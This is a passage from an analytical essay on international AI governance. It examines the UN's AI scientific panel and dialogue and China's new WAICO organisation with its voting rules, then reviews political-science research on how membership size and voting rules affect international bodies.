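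The first figure is less striking than it looks, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and only the G7's seven members could have taken part in all of them. The second figure matters more. The sample also included the AI principles of the G20 and the OECD, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, yet about 61% of UN members, mostly developing countries, had joined none of the initiatives. Most of these texts are not legally binding, so being absent had little legal effect on a government. But the states that were present chose the terms and the list of risks that later negotiators started from.

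The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue under the UN. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though it thought states might need one if the dangers became more serious. World leaders accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

The General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an institution.

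The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and reports once a year. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. Military uses are outside its scope. It has no power to inspect companies or demand their data. This is a serious handicap because the few companies that build frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them.

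Governments do not approve the AI Panel's text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates review the summary of each major report line by line, and all of them must accept it. That procedure lets every government try to weaken the wording, but it also makes the findings harder for governments to reject later. Without that step, the AI Panel can work faster, which matters for a technology that changes within months, but governments are freer to ignore its findings.

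Guterres chose forty people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This misdescribes the Panel, which cannot dictate anything, but a worry about where it might lead is more reasonable, because governments that want binding rules would probably cite its reports.

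The United States could not block the appointments, although it could have done so in the Security Council. Two American scientists are on the Panel, the most that any country may have. American participation therefore does not depend entirely on the American government, but the government's help would make the Panel's work much easier.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and other groups. The first session was held in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Under the resolution, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. Governments do not negotiate the summary, and it is not binding. In 2027 the co-chairs are also supposed to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which would be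 the Dialogue's first text negotiated by states.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that these initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He describes the UN as "in tatters", which seems harsh given that its two AI bodies are in their first year.

Shared evidence would still be useful. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference that argues for a system centred on the UN, cites a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the increase must reflect more journalists writing about AI. A panel that most governments trust could help establish how much of the increase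 is real. Governments could then start from the same facts, even if they still disagreed about what to do.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, a month before the Assembly set the terms for the Panel. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan were among them, and Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day he told a conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needs "a seat at the table," as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

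Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). By 9 November there were 38, according to Xinhua. SESEC's list does not include India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or any G7 or EU country.

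SESEC also reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population. Their national population figures add up to only about two fifths, and China accounts for more than 40% of that total.

Any state may join the organisation if the existing members approve its application. Magliveras finds that the agreement sets no criteria for membership. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. Magliveras thinks it could eventually issue binding principles without a new treaty. That looks doubtful, because the functions he lists are all forms of coordination and don't include the power to give members orders.

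WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, and the agreement creates no equivalent of the IAEA's Board. The Council holds a plenary session once a year and elects its own chair. Between sessions, the Secretariat in Shanghai will do most of the work unless the Council uses its power to create smaller bodies.

The Council can make valid decisions only when at least two thirds of all members are present. It tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

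| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13, which is one too few. Magliveras also warns that with three members a single vote could carry a decision, but that could happen only if the other member present abstained.

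The three-member case matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided to ratify it, before any other country had done so. Russia has accepted it too. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself was in force by then.

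An early start would give the first members an advantage. Under the agreement, the Council writes the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and its members are the states that have ratified. A few governments could therefore settle both before the other signatories had a vote. Latecomers could change the rules, but they would need two thirds of the votes.

Money could also bring influence. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of contributor and an extra class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's wealth. WAICO can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn income from joint projects. A company that sells AI to members could therefore help fund the organisation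 that advises them on buying it, and the main safeguard would be a Council vote.

### Scoring fifteen AI bodies

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what makes the new organisation different. In June 2026, a month before the signing, they scored fifteen AI institutions and documents on who may join and what they are for. Four of the five researchers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

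They placed membership on a scale from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. To measure purpose, they gave each body 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive number means that a body stresses sovereignty and development more than rights and safety. A body also received a point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows eight of the fifteen bodies.

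| Body or document | Orientation | Openness to members | Organisation (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
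| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation is open to all, applies no test of a country's values, and builds its agenda around development. Only China's 2023 initiative comes close, and it is a declaration rather than an organisation. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in their sample makes the gap between rich and poor countries central to its work, while six of the other seven do.

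The contrast with the Western bodies is convincing, but the claim that WAICO stands alone depends on the cutoff. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open, also scores above zero, and gets the top score for development. Guey and colleagues place it close to the centre because it is grounded in human rights, but its score is only half a point from the Chinese initiative's. The formula is also lopsided because it counts three principles as positive and two as negative. Scores can range from +3 to −2, so an institution that stressed all five equally would score +1 rather than zero.

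Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They scored WAICO from announcements and several of its rivals from finished legal texts, and announcements tend to be broader. They did not test whether different people would give the same scores. They chose fifteen prominent cases, although earlier researchers had counted more than a hundred. They left out the International Telecommunication Union, which is open to all states and works on the digital divide, arguing that it is a technical agency and not a general body for AI.

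WAICO's June score of one point out of five for organisation is out of date, because the founding agreement has since given it a charter, voting rules and provision for a secretariat and a budget.

They also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries, that it would impose no political condition on them, and that few would belong to the Global Partnership on AI. All three predictions have held so far, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia seem to belong to both bodies. But the predictions were not very risky, since China had spent a year presenting the organisation as one for developing countries, and press reports had already described which regions it was inviting.

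### One vote each, but one main supplier

China has one of WAICO's 38 votes, or 2.6%. Comsat had 61% when Intelsat began, so WAICO is far more equal on paper. If every member voted, China would need 12 allies to block a decision and 25 to pass one.

Voting shares, however, make a dominant member's power visible, which helps weaker members bargain it down, as other countries later did with Comsat's. China's influence over WAICO comes mainly from being the host and the leading supplier of technology, and amending the voting rules would not reduce either.

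China has already begun to offer benefits. At the July conference it announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and promised cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks the organisation mostly brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model, with staff who trained in China, may adopt Chinese standards without a Council vote, because those are the ones that work with its systems.

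In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that organisations that convene officials, train them and set technical standards gradually shape what counts as good practice, which members can then promote in more influential forums. He also objects to what he expects China to use WAICO to normalise, which is state control of information. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* likewise argues that the organisation does not need formal authority to influence how the world uses AI.

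But a government can depend on a supplier without always obeying it. Many of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government with its own copy can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, which it could not do with a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, notes in the CEIAS collection that open weights also prevent the makers from charging high prices. The government would still need chips, electricity and newer versions, so its independence would decrease over time.

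Members can also belong to other AI bodies. Kenya belongs to WAICO and was an early member of the Western-led network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil belongs to both WAICO and the Global Partnership. SESEC does not settle whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. One test would be whether the Council ever adopts a standard that Chinese companies dislike.

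Members began making requests at WAICO's first summit, held in Beijing in November. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Its delegate also condemned the military use of AI in the war against Iran, although the founding agreement covers only civilian uses. An Iranian official said that some members welcomed the ethics proposal. The request for computing power is harder to meet. Equal votes let small countries refuse a rule, and a majority could vote that everyone should have computing power, but only members with chips to spare could provide it.

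China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen that month, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The article adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep supply chains for AI and chips secure from China. The United States would have one vote among 39 in an organisation that its main rival founded and hosts. It has little reason to accept, since it can already deal with China directly through the AI dialogue and the planned incident channel.

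### Asking for control

None of these bodies limits what a developer may train or release. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asks for a UN institution to deal with the most capable models. It came out in September 2026, the same month as the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI.

Supporters could try to found such an institution in two ways. The General Assembly could create it by resolution, as it created the Panel, and no country could veto that. But the institution could not enter an American or Chinese data centre without permission, because the Assembly cannot give it powers over states that the Assembly itself lacks. Alternatively, countries could create it by treaty, which could include inspections and binding limits but would apply only to the countries that joined. If the United States and China stayed out, the treaty would not bind them, just as the treaty banning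 nuclear weapons does not bind the nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined it.

A treaty without those two countries would have somewhat more effect on AI than the nuclear ban has had on warheads, because AI companies want customers abroad and members could refuse to buy models from developers that ignored the limits. That threat would be serious from the European Union, Japan and India together, but much weaker from countries hoping for cheap access to the same models, as many of WAICO's members are.

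The Assembly's agreement on AI has limits. In November 2026 one of its committees reportedly approved a Russian-sponsored resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. That was 58% of the votes cast for and against, enough for the simple majority a committee requires. If the Assembly had treated the matter as an important question, which requires two thirds, the resolution would have needed 91 votes and failed with the same vote. Nine months earlier only two countries had voted against the Panel. States that agree to study AI together evidently do not agree on everything that follows, and a UN institution with real powers would have to deal with much more divisive questions than which forty scientists to appoint.

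The open bodies have at least formed quickly. WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, and the UN appointed its Panel within six months of setting the terms, while the American and Chinese governments took nearly three years to agree on a channel for incidents. But it is easier to agree quickly on a body that requires its members to give up almost nothing. Participation is also incomplete. The United States, whose companies build many of the models that most need limits, voted against the Panel and has not joined WAICO.

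The Panel could become more important if governments later agreed on such limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol use expert assessments, made at least every four years, to help decide whether to adjust its limits. The AI Panel will produce an assessment every year, but there is no treaty with limits that governments could adjust in response to its findings.

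## What studies across many organisations find

A writer can support almost any view of councils and assemblies by picking the right famous cases. Political scientists have therefore coded the rules of dozens or hundreds of organisations to see which patterns hold more widely. Three older theories suggest what they might find.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Raising the required number reduces the harm each member suffers from decisions that others take against its wishes. Under unanimity this harm is zero, because any member can block a decision. But raising the number also increases the burden of reaching agreement, which includes the value of bargains the group never makes. This burden rises steeply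 near unanimity, when each member can demand large concessions for its consent. The best rule minimises the sum of the harm and the burden.

Suppose a body has 15 members and *k* of them must agree. Let the cost of deciding be *k*² and the cost of being outvoted be *s* × (15 − *k*)², where *s* measures how much harm a bad decision could do. The sum is smallest when

*k* = 15*s* / (1 + *s*)

The best rule requires nine votes if *s* is 1.5 and 12 if *s* is 4. Buchanan and Tullock would therefore use different rules for different subjects, and they found no reason to treat a simple majority as special. They would require near-unanimity where a decision could take away a member's property or rights.

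Their advice is less clear for a dangerous technology, because failing to act may do as much harm as a bad decision. Higher stakes then increase both harms, and if both grow by the same factor, the best voting rule stays the same. Unanimity also protects only a council's members, so if the council consisted of the two states building the technology, the rule would not protect the other 191.

In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare requiring every member of a small body to agree with requiring the same number of votes in a larger one. Getting all 18 members of an 18-member body to agree is harder than getting any 18 of 35, because in the larger body a sponsor can seek another member's vote if one asks too much. If each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, all 18 agree 15% of the time, while at least 18 of 35 practically always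 do. In the Security Council, the sponsor of a draft can turn to another elected member if one holds out, but it has no substitute for Russia or the United States.

The same chapter contains a test for membership. A group should keep expanding as long as the harm it expects from those left outside is greater than the added difficulty of deciding with them inside. This gives members a good reason to admit a state that could build the machine or supply its parts, but no reason to admit one that can only suffer from an accident. The case for including the latter has to rest on fairness or consent.

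Buchanan and Tullock assume that members choose the rules without knowing whether they will usually win or lose. They admit that a group already in power would have no economic reason to give everyone else an equal say. The great powers of 1945 knew they would have the veto, so the theory is a better guide to what a fair-minded founder would choose than to what governments will sign.

### Starting with the most committed

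A body's founding members may also affect how much it demands later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that if a few committed states start alone and admit others later, they will reach a deeper agreement, one that requires more of its members, than if all the states had started together.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, nine states each want to cut a dangerous activity by a different amount, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Members vote on changes of ten percentage points at a time, and each change needs the support of two thirds of them. The three states that want the largest cuts begin alone, and the others join one by one, in descending order of the cut they want.

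| Members | Agreed cut |
|---|---|
| The three keenest states | 80% |
| The six keenest states | 70% |
| All nine, after joining one by one | 60% |
| All nine, starting together from no cut | 40% |

The last two rows, which have the same members and voting rule, show that a two-thirds requirement makes existing agreements hard to change. When all nine states start together, they cannot go beyond 40% because only five want to, one fewer than needed. When they join one by one, the less ambitious states cannot lower the 60% the founders agreed, because again only five want to.

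The example works only if the reluctant states join. A state that wants a 10% cut will accept 60% only if membership brings it something valuable, such as trade or money. The example also depends on the founders being the keenest states, whereas most proposals for a council choose the strongest. In AI, the two strongest states, the United States and China, have been reluctant to accept limits. If the three least ambitious states in the example had founded the body, they would have started with a cut of 20%.

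Two earlier cases fit the theory only loosely. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its conditions as it grew, but only after a serious failure in Iraq. The Montreal Protocol became stricter even as nearly every state joined, so a body can adopt stricter rules without staying small.

### When to keep states out

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, set out 16 conjectures about how states design institutions. They call them conjectures because they did not derive them formally. Three concern membership:

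- States restrict membership more when members have a stronger incentive to cheat.
- States restrict membership more when they are unsure what other states really want.
- States open membership more widely when they disagree more over how to divide the gains.

The first conjecture is based on the idea that cheating is harder to prevent in a large group, and that members will behave better if they can keep the benefits from outsiders. Under the second, a demanding entry test helps identify the states that mean to cooperate, since the others will not make the effort to pass it. NATO, for example, expects candidates to meet political and military standards before it admits them. The third applies when two rivals each worry that the other will gain more. Adding states makes that comparison less important and gives negotiators more ways to balance a country's losses against its gains elsewhere.

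Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal point out that the first and third conjectures conflict when a problem involves both cheating and a dispute over who gets what. Limits on AI would probably involve both. A government could gain a great deal by secretly training a forbidden model, which favours a small membership. But states also disagree about who should profit from the technology, and that favours a large one. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal suggest handling one problem through membership and the other by widening the agenda. For instance, a small group could negotiate the limits and offer other countries access to chips in a separate part of the same agreement.

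Two of their conjectures about voting conflict in a similar way. One is that individual states will have less control as the number of states grows, because many vetoes would paralyse the body. The other is that states will want more power to block decisions when they are uncertain about the consequences, as governments are with AI. A third conjecture is that states whose contributions matter most will get extra votes or a veto. The Security Council and the early Intelsat both fit this.

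### What voting rules states choose

Blake and Payton (2015) collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations in *Balancing design objectives*. Of these, 44% used majority voting in 2004, 18% used weighted voting, and 35% required unanimity or consensus. It is therefore common for every member to have a veto, but most organisations don't allow this.

The formal rule may not show how members actually decide. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded 219 organisations and found that the use of consensus had increased widely and abruptly. Other researchers find that majority voting has also become more common. Both trends are possible because an organisation may try for consensus first and vote only if that fails, as the chemical weapons body does. Gould argues that the spread of consensus made decisions more opaque. Consensus can hide both the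 pressure on a small state and the state that applied it, whereas a recorded vote shows who lost.

### Which rules produce more decisions

Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, provide the broadest test of whether rules affect output. They counted the decisions that the main bodies of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, took each year from 1980 to 2011. Because the EU takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission only about a dozen, they compared each organisation with its own past. They used two indices, one comparing a year's output with the previous three years and the other with the average of all earlier years. A score of 1 means no change. Both use logarithms, so a rise of 0.1 does not mean 10% more decisions.

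They also scored each organisation on how far its members had replaced the veto with majority voting. An increase in this score from 0.12 (the first quartile) to 0.37 (the third quartile) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. For comparison, after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting, the EU's long-term index rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, which corresponded to about 120 more decisions.

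The short-term results are less encouraging for organisations that work by consensus. According to the model's coefficients, extending majority voting increased output in the following year only in organisations that already scored above about 0.36, roughly a quarter of the sample. Below that level, output tended to fall at first. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention might therefore see little benefit for several years if they gave up consensus.

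| Change | Estimated effect on the long-term index |
|---|---|
| More majority voting, first to third quartile | +0.14 |
| More access for outside groups, where majority voting is least common | −0.17 |
| More access for outside groups, where majority voting is most common | +0.24 |
| 50 more member states | −0.1, but anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.2 |

The outside groups include companies, charities and scientists. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that these groups' expertise helps a body decide, but that a single government with a veto can make that expertise useless. Giving more authority to independent officials and courts was associated with fewer decisions, perhaps because governments then spent more effort watching those officials and courts.

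The last row is the most relevant to the choice between a small council and a universal body, but it is also the least informative. Sommerer and colleagues included membership mainly as a control and found no significant effect in their main models. But the range, calculated from their coefficient and its standard error, is so wide that 50 new members could have a larger effect, positive or negative, than the change in voting rules. When they varied the model, membership had a significant positive effect in one version and a significant negative effect in another.

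They also measured the size of the whole organisation, not of the body that takes the decisions. For the UN, they counted the Security Council's decisions but measured size by the entire UN membership. Their result therefore cannot show whether a council of 15 makes more decisions than an assembly of 193.

A count of decisions is a rough measure. A body that adopts ten empty statements scores higher than one that agrees on a single ban, and the index does not show how long a decision took or whether anyone obeyed it. Sommerer and colleagues defend the measure by pointing to the Security Council, which adopted more resolutions in the 1990s as its permanent members cast fewer vetoes. But the voting rule had not changed, and the increase came from better relations among the great powers.

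### Fair procedure or good results

Whether people accept a body's authority is easier to test, because researchers can describe an organisation in different ways and compare people's responses. The political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg did this in a survey experiment, published in 2019, on international bodies for the economy, climate and health. They surveyed people in four countries in different parts of the world. People's confidence in a body depended on both how it made decisions and what it achieved. Democratic procedure, expertise and fairness all mattered.

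This suggests that a council must do more than keep people safe to win acceptance, and that an open assembly must also achieve results. However, the experiment measured what citizens thought of a description. Governments decide whether to admit inspectors, and they may care more about their own seat than about fairness in general. Brazil, for example, left the League of Nations over its own seat on the Council.

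### Choosing a design to fit the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that states deliberately design institutions to suit the problems they face. If so, a correlation between size and success does not show that size caused the success. If states keep membership small when cheating is most tempting, small bodies would have the hardest problems and might fail more often than large ones even if their small size helped. Comparisons of voting rules could instead overstate the effect of majority voting, because governments that largely agree may be more willing to accept it and might have taken just as many decisions without it.

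Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that the size of an organisation's membership and the range of its work influence how far states give up their veto. If growth leads an organisation to adopt majority voting, and this lets it make more decisions, then growth has helped indirectly. Sommerer and colleagues would have missed this because they held the voting rule constant when estimating the effect of membership.

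Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members is related to an organisation's design, but only in general-purpose organisations. This mix is therefore less likely to cause errors in comparisons of specialised bodies, such as those for nuclear or chemical weapons.

The datasets also leave out organisations that were never created, such as the atomic authority proposed in 1946 and the world court proposed in 1907, which have no annual output to count. Studies of working organisations therefore provide little evidence about which designs governments will accept.

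The selection problem largely does not affect the survey experiment, because participants were randomly assigned the description they read. Nor does it affect the counts of voting rules, which only describe what states chose. The link between majority voting and output is less certain. Sommerer and colleagues compared each organisation with its own past, which removed the effect of permanent differences between organisations, such as working on an easier subject. They also adjusted for how similarly the members voted in the UN General Assembly. But they could not rule out that members became more willing to cooperate and then both changed the voting rule and took more decisions. The link was also no longer statistically significant when they stopped adjusting for permanent differences, or for events that affected all the organisations in the same year.

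Buchanan and Tullock's argument about holdouts does not depend on a correlation, and the Security Council's elected and permanent members illustrate it within a single body. There is no comparable evidence about the size of a council. A good test would need similar organisations that seated different numbers of states for reasons unrelated to the problems they faced, and governments rarely set the number of seats that way.
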